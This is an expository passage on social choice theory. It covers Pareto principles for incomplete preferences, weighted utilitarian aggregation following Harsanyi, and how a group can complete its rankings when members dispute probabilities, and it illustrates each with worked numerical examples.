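*Social Choice Under Incomplete, Cyclic Preferences* restates the Pareto principle for ballots that may be incomplete or cyclic. In Jobst Heitzig's basic version, the group must not choose option y if there is an available option x that every member strictly prefers to y, unless a chain of such unanimous preferences leads from y back to x. Without this exception, members with cyclic preferences could rule out every option.

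A stronger version counts only the members who compared the two options. A member who calls them equally good therefore prevents unanimity, but an undecided member does not. Heitzig argues that calling two options equally good can be a vote to treat them alike, whereas an undecided member may be leaving the decision to people who know or care more.

In the first version of the example, each of the three preferences is unanimous among those who compared the pair, and together they form a cycle, so the exception applies and the principle rules out nothing. With the two dissenters, no chain leads from b back to a, so the principle rules out b. Least squares, Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs violate the principle by putting b first.

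Whether this is a mistake depends on why the other voters didn't compare a with b. If they left the question to the one voter who knew both options, the group should follow that voter. If they never encountered both options, and all the voters are trying to estimate one correct order, the ten comparisons in favour of b over c and c over a are better evidence than the single direct comparison of a with b.

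A group that wants to follow the stronger principle can measure each majority as a share of the voters who compared the pair. Ranked pairs then accepts a over b first, with 100%, before b over c and c over a, which tie at 83%. The result is a > b > c if b over c is taken next, or c > a > b if c over a is. But this gives one voter's preference for a over b priority over a majority of five to one.

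## Completing a ranking with comparisons between people

The rules so far have used only members' rankings of the options, not how much each member gains or loses. In the four-option election, voter 1 prefers a to d and the other two prefer d to a. If voter 1 has much at stake and the others very little, the group might reasonably rank a above d. To do so, it needs a measure of each member's gains and a rate for comparing them between members.

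The measure comes from each person's preferences between lotteries. Suppose voter 1 is indifferent between b for certain and a coin toss between a and d. If d is at 0 on voter 1's scale and a is at 10, b must be at 5. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that a person ranks lotteries by their average value on such a scale if the person's preferences meet four conditions: they are complete, they are transitive, they don't jump when probabilities change slightly (continuity), and the order of two lotteries doesn't change when both are mixed with the same third one (independence).

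Suppose the three voters have these utilities, which agree with their ballots:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Voter 3 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 7 |

The zero and unit of each scale are arbitrary, so the table doesn't imply that voter 1 cares as much about getting a instead of d as voter 2 does about getting b instead of a.

### Harsanyi's theorem

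In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that if a group's preferences between lotteries also satisfy the four conditions, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then its utility is a weighted sum of theirs:

W = β₁U₁ + … + βₙUₙ + γ.

The constant γ makes no difference to the ranking. To see why the theorem holds, suppose a coin toss decides between two lotteries. Each member's utility for the coin toss is the average of their utilities for the two lotteries, and the same is true of the group's utility. The group's utility can depend only on the members' utilities, because lotteries that are equally good for every member are equally good for the group. So averaging the members' utilities always averages the group's, and given continuity, only a weighted sum plus a constant has this property.

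Pareto indifference alone allows negative weights, which would make a member's gain count against an option. d'Aspremont and Mongin (2018), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, explain that strong Pareto makes every weight positive. Conversely, any strictly positive weights give a completion of the Pareto relation between lotteries, because the weighted sum stays the same if everyone is indifferent and rises if someone gains and nobody loses.

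The theorem leaves open which positive weights to use. In the election, the choice can put any of a, b and c first:

| Weights of voters 1, 2, 3 | Totals for a, b, c, d | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 14, 15, 16, 10 | c, b, a, d |
| 3, 1, 1 | 34, 25, 20, 10 | a, b, c, d |
| 1, 3, 1 | 14, 35, 24, 16 | b, c, d, a |
| 1, 1, 3 | 22, 15, 36, 24 | c, d, a, b |

Here, tripling one voter's weight is enough to make the group's ranking match that voter's own. Measuring voter 1's utility from 0 to 30 instead of 0 to 10 would have the same effect, so "equal weights" has no definite meaning until the group has chosen a scale for each voter's utility.

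The weights behind a given group ranking are unique, up to a common factor, if for each member there are two lotteries that everyone else considers equally good but that member does not. The election meets this condition. For example, a lottery that gives a, b and c with chances of 14, 3 and 21 in 38 is as good as d for voters 2 and 3, but better for voter 1. Weights in different proportions therefore always rank some lotteries differently, even if they rank a, b, c and d the same way. Uniqueness lets us work out the weights from a ranking the group already has, but it doesn't help the group choose a ranking.

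### Putting everyone on the same scale

One way to fix the weights is to score each member's worst option 0 and best option 1, then add the scores across members. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) derive two versions of this rule from axioms. One takes each member's best and worst options from the current menu, and the other takes them from all possible options.

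They borrow an example from Pearce about five kindergarten children. Under option x, four of them get 1001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If x and y are the only options on the scale, each child's preference counts as one full unit and x wins by 4 to 1. But if the scale also includes outcomes in which one of the other children dies, the extra toy is a tiny part of each of the four children's scales, while the cure is a large part of the fifth child's, so y wins.

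Scaling to the menu also means that withdrawing one option can reverse the order of two others. In the election, the rule ranks a above d, by 1.4 to 1.0, when all four options are available. If b withdraws, voter 2's scale runs only from a to c, voter 3's starts at a instead of b, and d beats a by 1.25 to 1. Scaling over all possible options avoids this, but somebody has to decide what counts as possible, and adding one terrible outcome for voter 1 would shrink voter 1's influence on how the other options are ranked.

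### Agreements between pairs

Baucells and Shapley (2008), in *Multiperson utility*, derive the weights from agreements between members. Each member has complete preferences between lotteries, but a coalition's preferences may be incomplete. Under the extended Pareto rule, if two coalitions with no member in common both find x at least as good as y, so does their union, and the union's preference is strict if either coalition's is.

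Harsanyi's theorem implies that a pair of members that can rank all lotteries must rank them by a weighted sum of their two utilities. A single agreement is then enough to fix the relative weight of their utilities. Suppose voters 1 and 2 agree that a and c are equally good for them as a pair. In moving from a to c, voter 1 loses 8 units and voter 2 gains 4, so one unit for voter 2 counts as much as two for voter 1. Suppose voters 2 and 3 also agree that b and d are equally good for them as a pair. In moving from b to d, voter 2 loses 7 units and voter 3 gains 7, so their units count equally.

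These two agreements complete the ranking for all three voters. The extended Pareto rule requires the group to keep the first exchange rate when applied to the pair 1 and 2 together with voter 3, and the second when applied to voter 1 together with the pair 2 and 3. The weights must therefore be 1, 2 and 2. The totals for a, b, c and d are then 18, 25, 30 and 20, which gives the ranking c, b, d, a.

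They also settle how voters 1 and 3 must compare their gains, since one unit for voter 3 equals one for voter 2, which equals two for voter 1. Baucells and Shapley call this a "no arbitrage" condition, as with currencies. Suppose voters 1 and 3 instead insist on counting their units equally. We can then change the lottery in three steps:

1. Voter 1 loses 2 units and voter 2 gains 1.
2. Voter 2 loses 1 unit and voter 3 gains 1.
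3. Voter 3 loses 1 unit and voter 1 gains 1.

Such steps are possible, on a smaller scale if necessary, because some changes in the probabilities affect only one voter. At each step the pair is indifferent and so is the third voter, so the extended Pareto rule makes the group indifferent. By transitivity, the group must be indifferent between the start and the end. But voter 1 has lost a unit and nobody else has gained, so the rule also requires the group to prefer the start.

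To escape the contradiction, the group has to ignore one of the three agreements, and the result depends on which one:

| Agreements that count | Weights | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 with 2, and 2 with 3 | 1, 2, 2 | c, b, d, a |
| 1 with 2, and 1 with 3 | 1, 2, 1 | b, c, a, d |
| 1 with 3, and 2 with 3 | 1, 1, 1 | c, b, a, d |

In a group of n members, n − 1 agreements are enough if they connect everyone. Twenty people need only 19 agreements, although they form 190 pairs. We find a member's weight by multiplying the exchange rates along the chain of agreements from a chosen member to that member. In *Group Decisions With Multiple Criteria*, Baucells and Sarin (2002) regard it as an empirical question whether the choice of pairs systematically affects the weights.

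Baucells and Sarin's method lets pairs of group members compromise on whatever they find easiest to discuss. In one example, a marketing department would pay up to $10 million to launch a product six months earlier, a research department would pay up to $5 million, and they settle on $8 million. If we measure each department's utility in millions of dollars, marketing gains 2 units from the earlier launch at that price and research loses 3. So the departments have agreed, perhaps without noticing, that marketing's units count 1.5 times as much as research's.

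A pair that compromises separately on every question can contradict itself. Baucells and Sarin describe two people whose utilities both run from 0 for $0 to 1 for $1,000. The first person's utility is 0.20 for $200 and 0.50 for $500, and the second's is 0.40 and 0.75. If they agree on 0.55 for $500, they have given the first person 80% of the weight, so their joint utility for $200 must be 0.24. Suppose they choose 0.32 instead. As a pair, they would then prefer a lottery with a 75% chance of $200 and a 12% chance of $1,000 (expected utility 0.36) to a 60% chance of $500 (expected utility 0.33), even though each of them individually prefers the 60% chance of $500.

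Agreements can involve more than two people. Baucells and Samet (2018), in *Coalition preferences with individual prospects*, show that a group's ranking is complete if coalitions with complete rankings cover the group and a chain of overlaps connects them. In a group of seven, for example, complete rankings for the coalitions {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4}, {3, 5, 6} and {4, 7} are enough. Each coalition's ranking fixes the proportions between its members' weights, and a member who belongs to two coalitions puts both coalitions' weights on a common scale.

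This result requires each member to have a pair of lotteries that matters only to them, which is possible only if there are more options than members. Baucells and Samet give a case with four members in which the utilities of any three are independent but those of all four together are not. The coalitions {1, 2} and {2, 3, 4} have complete rankings and share a member, yet the whole group's ranking is incomplete. Agreements between pairs of members would still be enough to complete it.

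The main weakness of this approach is its assumption that each pair can reach an agreement. It therefore replaces one large gap in the group's preferences with n − 1 smaller ones that the members must fill. The resulting weights may also reflect who bargains best. Shapley (1967) had already linked weights to negotiation in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, accepting an outcome only if some scaling of the players' utilities makes it both efficient and equitable.

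### When the weights are only partly settled

A group may agree on a range of weights without agreeing on exact ones. It can then rank one option at least as high as another if that ranking holds under every set of weights in the range. Amartya Sen introduced this idea in 1970 as partial comparability. If the range consists of all positive weights, the result is the Pareto relation for lotteries. As the range narrows, the ranking gains comparisons and keeps every weak preference it had.

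In the election, option a has a higher total than option d on the scales above exactly when voter 1 has more than 3/13 (about 23%) of the total weight. If the group allows voter 1 any share from 20% to 50%, a and d are unranked. If it raises the lower limit to 25%, a is above d.

The group could also limit how unequal the weights may be:

| Largest weight, at most | Strict preferences shared by all admissible weights |
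|---|---|
| any multiple of the smallest | c over d |
| 2 times the smallest | c over d |
| 1.5 times the smallest | a, b and c over d |
| 1.2 times the smallest | a, b and c over d; c over a |
| 1.1 times the smallest | the full ranking c, b, a, d |

A rough agreement can therefore be enough to rank a short list of options, but not to rank every lottery, because weights in different proportions always produce different rankings of some lotteries.

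Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, prove that partial rankings of this kind are the only ones possible under Harsanyi's other conditions. If the members' preferences are complete and the group's may have gaps, the group must be using a convex set of non-negative weights and ranking lotteries by unanimity among them. (A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members.)

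A group that needs a decision can use a second rule when different weights give conflicting rankings. Danan (2022), in *Partial Utilitarianism*, proposes looking first for unanimity among the admissible weights and, if there is none, ranking options by their lowest weighted average. If the largest weight can be up to twice the smallest, the lowest averages are 4.4 for c, 3.75 for b, 3.5 for a and 2.5 for d, so the ranking is c, b, a, d.

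This second rule compares both how well off people are and how much they gain, so the zeros of the scales now matter. It also violates independence. Suppose two people want an indivisible prize worth 1 to either of them, and each person's share of the weight may be anywhere from 25% to 75%. Giving the prize to either person has a lowest weighted average of 0.25, but tossing a coin for it has an average of 0.5 whatever the weights. The group is therefore indifferent about which person gets the prize but prefers a coin toss to giving it to either one, which is inconsistent with expected utility. Many people find this preference fair, and the economist Peter Diamond used a similar case against Harsanyi in 1967.

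People can also agree on how to measure welfare but disagree about inequality. *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness* (Miyagishima and Yoshida, 2026) considers groups that apply several increasing, concave functions to everyone's welfare and add up the results under each function. One outcome is at least as good as another when its total is at least as high under every function. Suppose two people could have welfare levels of 4 and 4, or of 1 and 10. The plain sum is higher for the second outcome (11 against 8), but the sum of logarithms is higher for the first, so the two outcomes are unranked if the group uses both functions. Levels of 3 and 3 are better than 1 and 4 under all such functions.

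### When members are undecided themselves

Some gaps in a group's ranking arise because its members are undecided. An undecided member can be represented by a set of utility functions, and prefers one lottery to another only when all the functions agree. Danan and colleagues prove that, under a mild technical condition, each utility function the group uses must then be a weighted sum of one function from each member's set. The group may use just one such sum, which gives it a complete ranking even though every member's ranking has gaps.

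Mandler (2016) argues in *Distributive justice for behavioral welfare economics* that adding utilities can lead to a decision without settling those questions. Suppose Ann and Bob must share 12 units of food and 10 of medicine. Each has a utility for food and a utility for medicine but cannot weigh one against the other. Few redistributions are then clearly better or worse for either of them, so many allocations are Pareto optimal.

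Suppose a planner judges that each person's utility for each good is the square root of the amount, except that medicine counts double for Ann, who is ill. The best division of the food is 6 units each, and the best division of the medicine is 8 for Ann and 2 for Bob. The planner doesn't have to weigh food against medicine, because the weights would not change the best division of either. Mandler proves that there is always a unique best allocation if the utility of each good doesn't depend on the others and each extra unit adds less than the one before. The ranking is still incomplete. For instance, it doesn't compare an allocation that divides the food better with one that divides the medicine better.

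This works only for questions of distribution. Mandler points out that it does not help decide how much to consume now and how much to invest if people cannot decide that for themselves. The result can also conflict with unanimity. If Ann always cares much more about food than medicine, and Bob the reverse, both would gain by trading away from the planner's allocation. Mandler shows that, under the same conditions, such conflicts disappear once people are undecided enough.

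Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, take the opposite approach and require the group to respect its members' indecision. Under their Pareto* principle, if no member finds x at least as good as y, the group must not either. Suppose some members prefer policy A to policy B and the rest cannot compare them. The ordinary Pareto principle does not apply here, but under Pareto* the group must not find B at least as good as A.

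Kurata and Nakamura assume that some outcome is better than another under every utility function of every member. Pareto* then holds exactly when, for each way of picking one utility function per member, the group uses some weighted sum of those functions. If all members have the same set of utility functions, Pareto and Pareto* together require the group to use that set too, up to changes of scale.

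Pareto* also prevents the group from filling a gap that all members share. If nobody can compare x and y, nobody finds either at least as good as the other, so the group must leave them unranked. Kurata and Nakamura call this weaker requirement Pareto Incomparability. They derive only a necessary condition from it. For each sufficiently independent choice of two functions per member, the group must use some combination that gives the first functions non-negative weights and the second functions non-positive weights. Neither principle stops a group from completing the Pareto relation in the four-option election, because each voter there has a complete ranking and the gaps come from disagreement between voters.

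Pareto Incomparability would sometimes rule out a ranking made by Mandler's planner. Suppose Ann starts with 2 units of food and all the medicine, and Bob with 10 units of food and no medicine. Moving to the planner's allocation gives Ann more food and less medicine, and Bob the reverse, so neither can say whether they are better off. Yet the move improves the division of both goods. The planner seems to be right, because Ann and Bob are each undecided about their own welfare, while the planner is judging fairness between them. The principle is more convincing when members are judging what is best for the group, because if none of them can rank two options, nobody in the group has a reason to rank them.

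### Are the weights measurements?

Critics object that the weights are value judgements presented as measurements. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) quote Sen's complaint that Harsanyi's theorem contains "no independent concept of individual utilities" that could be added up to give social welfare. The utilities come from choices between lotteries, and Harsanyi (2008) reports in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that Kenneth Arrow and John Rawls dismissed such utilities as mere attitudes to gambling.

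Fleurbaey and Mongin's reply starts with a classical utilitarian who already has an independent idea of welfare. If this person's ranking extends to lotteries and satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and the Pareto principle, then by Harsanyi's theorem it must also be a weighted sum of the utilities that people reveal through their choices between lotteries. This connects welfare to the revealed utilities, but only for someone who can already compare people's welfare.

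Sen also wanted weights that stay the same when the utilities change. Mongin (1994) proved a version of the theorem with such weights. This version covers many possible combinations of utilities and requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on the members' utilities for those two. Adding anonymity makes the weights equal. But the axioms apply to utility numbers, so equal weights are fair only if someone has already put the numbers on a common scale.

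Harsanyi defends comparing people's gains on the grounds that we do it all the time, for instance when deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. If the same psychological laws explain everyone's satisfactions, given their circumstances and character, a comparison estimates a fact, so it can be wrong but still meaningful. Harsanyi admits that some comparisons may be impossible, such as comparing how much different people enjoy an obscure form of abstract art. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, suggests a common unit, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. However, someone who can taste 0.1 grams of sugar in coffee doesn't necessarily enjoy it more than someone who can't, so treating these units as equal across people is a value judgement.

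The best reply is that the weights are partly value judgements, but a group cannot complete its ranking without making them. By Harsanyi's theorem, any completion that satisfies the expected-utility conditions uses some set of weights, even if nobody has stated them. If the group in the election puts a above d, it has given voter 1 more than 3/13 of the total weight. It could avoid this commitment by leaving the pair unranked or by giving up one of the conditions. If it does neither, stating the weights lets the members see what they have assumed and argue about it. To defend putting a above d, they need to show only that voter 1 should have more than 3/13 of the weight, not defend an exact set of weights.

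All of this assumes that the members agree on how likely each outcome is. If they disagree, the weighted-sum result need not hold.

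## Completing a ranking when probabilities are disputed

When members disagree about how likely the outcomes are, a group may do badly by following even a unanimous preference.

Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, describe two politicians, Ann and Bob, considering a reform. The status quo gives each of them a utility of 0. The reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70 in state A, and the reverse in state B. If Ann gives state A a probability of 80% and Bob gives it 20%, each expects 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10 from the reform, so both prefer it. But their utilities under the reform add up to −40 in both states, so a group that weights them equally must prefer the status quo, whatever probability it gives state A.

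This is spurious unanimity. Ann and Bob disagree about both values and facts, and the two disagreements cancel out. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives an example in which supporters and opponents of an amendment may all vote to require a two-thirds majority, because each side believes it has more than two thirds of the voters.

Hylland and Zeckhauser showed in 1979 that Harsanyi's theorem fails when members disagree about probabilities. If the members and the group all maximise expected utility, each with one exact probability for every state, the group can respect every unanimous preference only if all members with a positive weight share the same probabilities. If no two members share the same probabilities, the group can do this only if one member is a dictator.

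### Preferences that hold under every plausible probability

The economist Truman Bewley proposed a kind of preference that doesn't require exact probabilities. A person with Bewley preferences has a utility function u and a set P of probability distributions that the person considers plausible. Policy f is at least as good as policy g if

Σ p(s)u(f(s)) ≥ Σ p(s)u(g(s)) for every p in P,

where the sums run over the possible states s. It is strictly better if the inequality is also strict for at least one p in P. These preferences are transitive, but they have gaps unless P contains only one distribution. If Ann considers any probability from 20% to 80% plausible for state A, the expected utility of the reform ranges from −50 to 10, and Ann cannot rank it against the status quo.

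A group can use Bewley preferences to reach a complete ranking in two steps. It first builds an incomplete ranking from its members' unanimous judgments, which requires choosing a set of probabilities for the group. It then completes that ranking so that it can make a decision.

### Which probabilities the group may use

In *Robust Social Decisions*, Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016) study the first step. In their example, the European Commission is evaluating a climate policy. The French government thinks the probability of 4°C of warming under this policy is between 10% and 50%, and the British government thinks it is between 40% and 60%.

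Suppose the Commission respects every unanimous preference, and each government has some pair of outcomes that matters only to it. Then the Commission's utility must be a weighted sum of the governments' utilities, and its probabilities must be plausible to every government with a positive weight. The Commission can use only probabilities from 40% to 50%.

To see why, suppose the Commission also used 55%, which France rules out. Consider a bet that affects only France, which loses 1 unit if warming reaches 4°C and gains 1 otherwise. If p is the probability of reaching 4°C, the expected gain is 1 − 2p. France puts p at no more than 50%, so it finds the bet at least as good as nothing. Britain is indifferent, so the Commission must also find the bet at least as good as nothing. But it can't if it uses 55%, because the expected gain is then −0.1.

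Danan and colleagues also study a weaker principle, which requires the group to follow a unanimous preference between two policies only when all members have the same preferences over the policies' possible outcomes and all mixtures of those outcomes. This rules out spurious agreement like Ann and Bob's, because Ann and Bob want opposite outcomes. Under this principle, the group may use any weighted average of probabilities that its members find plausible.

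| French range | British range | Respecting all unanimity | Respecting it only where tastes agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–50% | 40–60% | within 40–50% | within 10–60% |
| 10–40% | 40–60% | exactly 40% | within 10–60% |
| 10–30% | 40–60% | one government gets no weight | within 10–60% |

Oddly, if the Commission respects all unanimity, it gets a complete ranking in the second row although neither government has one. The ranking is complete because the governments agree on less than they did in the first row. If the French upper limit falls even slightly below 40%, one government must lose all its influence.

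Treating some probabilities as more plausible than others does not help. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, gives each distribution p a score c(p), which is 0 for the most plausible distributions and higher for the rest. Policy f is at least as good as g if, for every p, the expected utility of f plus c(p) is at least the expected utility of g. A less plausible distribution therefore blocks this preference only if g has a larger advantage under it. Nakamura proves that the group's score for p must be at least each member's score multiplied by that member's weight. Suppose France finds 40% the most plausible and Britain finds 41% the most plausible, though both take the whole range from 10% to 60% seriously. If both have positive weights, the group's score is above 0 for every probability, but in the model at least one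 probability must have a score of 0, so one government must again get no weight.

The weaker principle avoids this, but it gives the Commission a lot of freedom. In the third row, the Commission could use 35%, which neither government finds plausible, or use only 10% and ignore Britain's view of the climate. In 2014, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler proposed a different test, which counts a unanimous preference only if there is a single probability at which everyone affected would gain. Ann and Bob's reform fails this test because Ann gains only if the probability of state A is above 70%, and Bob only if it is below 30%.

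### When nobody is sure

Kurata and Nakamura also apply their Pareto* principle to disputed probabilities. Under this principle, the group may find f at least as good as g only if some member does. This requirement leads to a worse impossibility than the ordinary Pareto principle does.

Suppose Ann and Bob both consider every probability from 20% to 80% plausible for state A. Ann expects 10 from the reform at one end of this range, and Bob expects 10 at the other, so neither finds the status quo at least as good as the reform. By Pareto*, the group must not find it at least as good either. But with equal weights, the reform's total is −40 in both states, so the status quo is better under every probability. The same contradiction arises when Ann has anywhere from 30% to 70% of the weight, and changing the stakes produces it for other shares.

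Spurious unanimity is therefore possible even when people share the same range, because they can rely on different parts of it. Kurata and Nakamura prove that under Pareto*, and given the same diversity of tastes as before, two or more members can have positive weight only if they share one exact probability distribution. Otherwise one member's utility determines the group's.

If Pareto* applies only where tastes agree, the impossibility disappears. The group's set must then contain a weighted average of the members' distributions for every way of picking one plausible distribution per member. If the two governments' ranges are 10–50% and 40–60%, the Commission must include every probability from 40% to 50%. For example, it must include 45% because both governments could be assigned 45%, and the only average would then be 45%. If the ranges are 10–30% and 40–60%, it must include at least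 one probability from 30% to 40%. This requirement seems a sensible addition to the weaker principle of Danan and colleagues, under which the Commission could discard probabilities that both governments accept.

The restricted Pareto* principle also limits how the group can complete its ranking, because no exact probability satisfies it when the governments' probability ranges overlap by more than a single point. A group that accepts the principle must therefore apply it only to the incomplete ranking and complete the ranking in a separate step.

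### How caution leads to the worst case

Suppose the Commission is deciding whether to build flood defences, which would not affect the climate. The table gives the group's utilities and the expected utility at each end of the range 10–60%.

| | 4°C reached | 4°C not reached | Expected at 10% | Expected at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 60 | 20 | 24 | 44 |
| Don't build | 10 | 50 | 46 | 26 |

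Building is better if the probability of 4°C is above 37.5%. A Commission that uses only probabilities from 40% to 50% therefore ranks building higher, but one that uses probabilities from 10% to 60% leaves the two options unranked.

Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, offer axioms for completing such a ranking. They call a preference objectively rational if the decision maker can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince the decision maker that it is wrong. The Bewley preference plays the first role and its completion the second. Two axioms connect them:

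- **Consistency:** if f is at least as good as g in the Bewley preference, it is at least as good in the completion.
- **Default to Certainty:** if f is not at least as good as a certain outcome x in the Bewley preference, the completion ranks x strictly above f.

If the completion is also transitive and continuous, it must rank policies by their lowest expected utility over the plausible probabilities.

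1. The completion ranks certain outcomes as the Bewley preference does. If x is better than y, then y is not at least as good as x, so Default to Certainty puts x strictly above y. Consistency preserves ties.
2. Building has an expected utility of at least 24 under every plausible probability. By Consistency, it ranks at least as high as a certain outcome worth 24.
3. Take any certain outcome worth more than 24. Building is worse than this outcome at a probability of 10%, so Default to Certainty puts the certain outcome strictly above building.
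4. Certain outcomes worth 24.1, 24.01 and so on all rank above building. By continuity, a certain outcome worth exactly 24 ranks at least as high as building, so by step 2 the two are tied.
5. In the same way, not building ties with a certain outcome worth 26. By transitivity, not building ranks higher.

Gilboa and colleagues also use a weaker axiom, Caution, which lets the completion tie x with f instead of ranking x strictly higher. Caution leads to the same rule if the completion also meets further conditions. For example, a policy that does at least as well as another in every state never ranks below it, and mixing each of two policies with the same certain outcome doesn't change their order.

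Default to Certainty is a strong assumption because it rejects a policy in favour of a certain outcome if even one plausible probability supports doing so, however many others favour the policy. The worst-case rule also judges each policy at a different probability, here 10% for building and 60% for not building. Gilboa and colleagues accept that Caution is demanding and that many people find the worst-case rule unreasonable. Without Caution, the group could use the worst case over a smaller set of probabilities, or use a single probability from the set.

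### Varying the degree of caution

Danan and colleagues describe a much larger family of completions. A variable-caution rule ranks each policy f by

V(f) = α(f) × (lowest expected utility of f) + (1 − α(f)) × (highest expected utility of f),

where both extremes are over the group's plausible probabilities and α(f) is between 0 and 1. The worst-case rule sets α to 1 for every policy. A constant α between 0 and 1 gives a criterion that Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951, which balances pessimism against optimism.

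They prove that every transitive completion that satisfies a mild continuity condition has this form. A completion can't rank a policy below a guaranteed outcome whose utility equals the policy's lowest expected utility, or above one whose utility equals its highest. By continuity, the completion must then rank the policy equal to some guaranteed outcome between these two, and α(f) gives the position of that outcome's utility between them.

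Since α can differ between policies, the theorem covers very different attitudes. With a constant α, building scores 44 − 20α and not building scores 46 − 20α, so not building always scores higher. If the Commission instead uses a single probability of 50%, building is worth 40 and not building 30, which is equivalent to setting α to 0.2 for building and 0.8 for not building. The Commission may simply have settled on a probability, so it would be misleading to describe it as cautious about one policy and bold about the other.

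Some choices of α don't give a completion, because they reverse part of the existing ranking. Suppose an improved plan for the defences is worth 1 unit more than the original in both states. If the group sets α to 1 for the improved plan and 0 for the original, the improved plan scores 25 and the original scores 44, so the worse plan ranks higher. The group must rule out such reversals separately.

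### What these completions lose

The standard definition of a completion requires it to keep every weak and strict preference of the original relation. In this literature, a completion still has to keep every weak preference, but it has to keep strict preferences only between outcomes that are certain.

The difference matters most when the group considers every probability from 0% to 100% plausible. Suppose one policy pays 1 in state A and 0 in state B, and another always pays 0. The first is never worse and sometimes better, so the Bewley preference ranks it strictly higher. But its worst case is 0, so the worst-case rule ties the two. A narrower range doesn't remove the problem. With the range 10–60%, building the flood defences is better than a certain 24 at every probability except 10%, where the two are equal, so the rule still ties them.

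Valenzuela-Stookey (2020), in *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty*, points out that in many models of incomplete preference, a completed ranking cannot be cautious and continuous while keeping all strict preferences. When a policy pays either 1 or 0 and all probabilities are plausible, a cautious ranking places every certain outcome worth more than 0 at least as high as the policy. By continuity, a certain 0 must also rank at least as high, so the ranking loses the strict preference for the policy over a certain 0.

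Valenzuela-Stookey suggests giving up continuity. A policy would then rank higher if it is at least as good in every state and better in some, and we would use the worst case only to rank the remaining pairs. But combining this idea with worst-case expected utility makes ties intransitive. Suppose three policies yield utilities of (2, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) in states A and B. The first is better than the second, but the third ties with both because all three have a worst case of 0.

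A group can avoid this by comparing policies by their worst-case expected utility first, then breaking ties by expected utility at one probability strictly inside its range of plausible probabilities. If one policy is at least as good as another at every plausible probability and better at some, it is better at every probability strictly inside the range. The tie-break therefore keeps all the strict preferences, so the result is a completion in the standard sense.

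A group can have any two of the three properties. The worst-case rule is cautious and continuous. The rule with the tie-break is cautious and keeps every strict preference. Ranking policies by expected utility at one probability inside the range is continuous and keeps every strict preference, but not cautious. For a group that wants to respect unanimity, giving up continuity seems the smallest sacrifice, because it affects only policies whose worst cases are equal.

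Another way to avoid the conflict is to start with fewer strict preferences. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) studies a more demanding relation, whose completions keep all its strict preferences. These completions also rank policies by a mixture of the worst and best cases.

### Rankings that are partly complete or partly transitive

A group could call f at least as good as g whenever at least one plausible probability supports that judgment, instead of completing a Bewley preference. Lehrer and Teper studied these "justifiable" preferences in 2011. They are complete but not transitive, much like the rankings produced by the Pareto extension rule, which treats incomparable options as tied. With the range 10–60%, building the defences ties with not building, even after a small improvement to the plan.

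Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, look at preferences between these two extremes. We can think of a group that consults several panels of experts, each with its own set of probabilities. There are two natural tests for whether f is at least as good as g:

- At least one panel agrees unanimously that it is.
- Every panel has at least one probability that supports it.

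They also weaken transitivity, requiring only that if a guaranteed outcome x is at least as good as a policy f, and f is at least as good as a guaranteed outcome y, then x is at least as good as y. This rules out, for example, a policy that is at least as good as a guaranteed $200 but no better than a guaranteed $100.

Among the preferences considered, the complete ones are those that accept f over g when either test does. Those that satisfy the weakened transitivity accept it only when both tests do. To get both properties, the group scores the advantage of f over g under each test and accepts f if the average of the two scores is at least 0. For the first test, it finds the smallest advantage within each panel and uses the largest of these as the score. For the second, it finds the largest advantage within each panel and uses the smallest of these.

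When there are only two states, the average rule is the same as using a single probability. If the French and British governments are the two panels, that probability is 45%, the midpoint of the overlap between their ranges, and building the flood defences wins by 38 to 32. If the French range is instead 10–30%, the probability is 35%, the midpoint of the gap between the ranges, and not building wins by 36 to 34. The rule therefore gives a full ranking whether or not the ranges overlap. With three or more states, which is more realistic, the rule can still be intransitive among uncertain policies, so it may fail to give a ranking.

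### Changing the ranking after learning more

A worst-case ranking can also reverse when new information arrives. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, give an example about climate sensitivity, the amount of warming that would follow from a doubling of carbon dioxide. A panel of experts agrees that the probability of low sensitivity is one third, but knows nothing about how the other two thirds divide between medium and high. Two policies pay the following utilities:

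| | Low | Medium | High | Worst case today | Worst case after learning "not high" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy F | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Policy G | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.7 | 0 |

Today the worst-case rule favours G, which pays 10 with a known probability of two thirds. Suppose the experts will learn tomorrow whether sensitivity is high. If it is, both policies pay 10. If it isn't, the probability of low sensitivity could be anywhere from one third to one, so G's worst case falls to 0 and F ranks higher. The group chooses G today even though it knows that tomorrow it will either be indifferent or wish it had chosen F.

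The reversal comes from completing the ranking by the worst case. Bewley preferences, which leave the ranking incomplete, avoid such reversals (they are "dynamically consistent") if the group updates every plausible probability distribution by Bayes' rule.

Bastianello and colleagues repair the rule by adding distributions to the panel's set. Each new distribution combines one expert's probabilities for what the group will learn with other experts' updated probabilities after learning it. If the possible findings are E₁, …, Eₙ, the enlarged set contains every distribution of the form

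P₀(E₁) × P₁(· | E₁) + … + P₀(Eₙ) × Pₙ(· | Eₙ),

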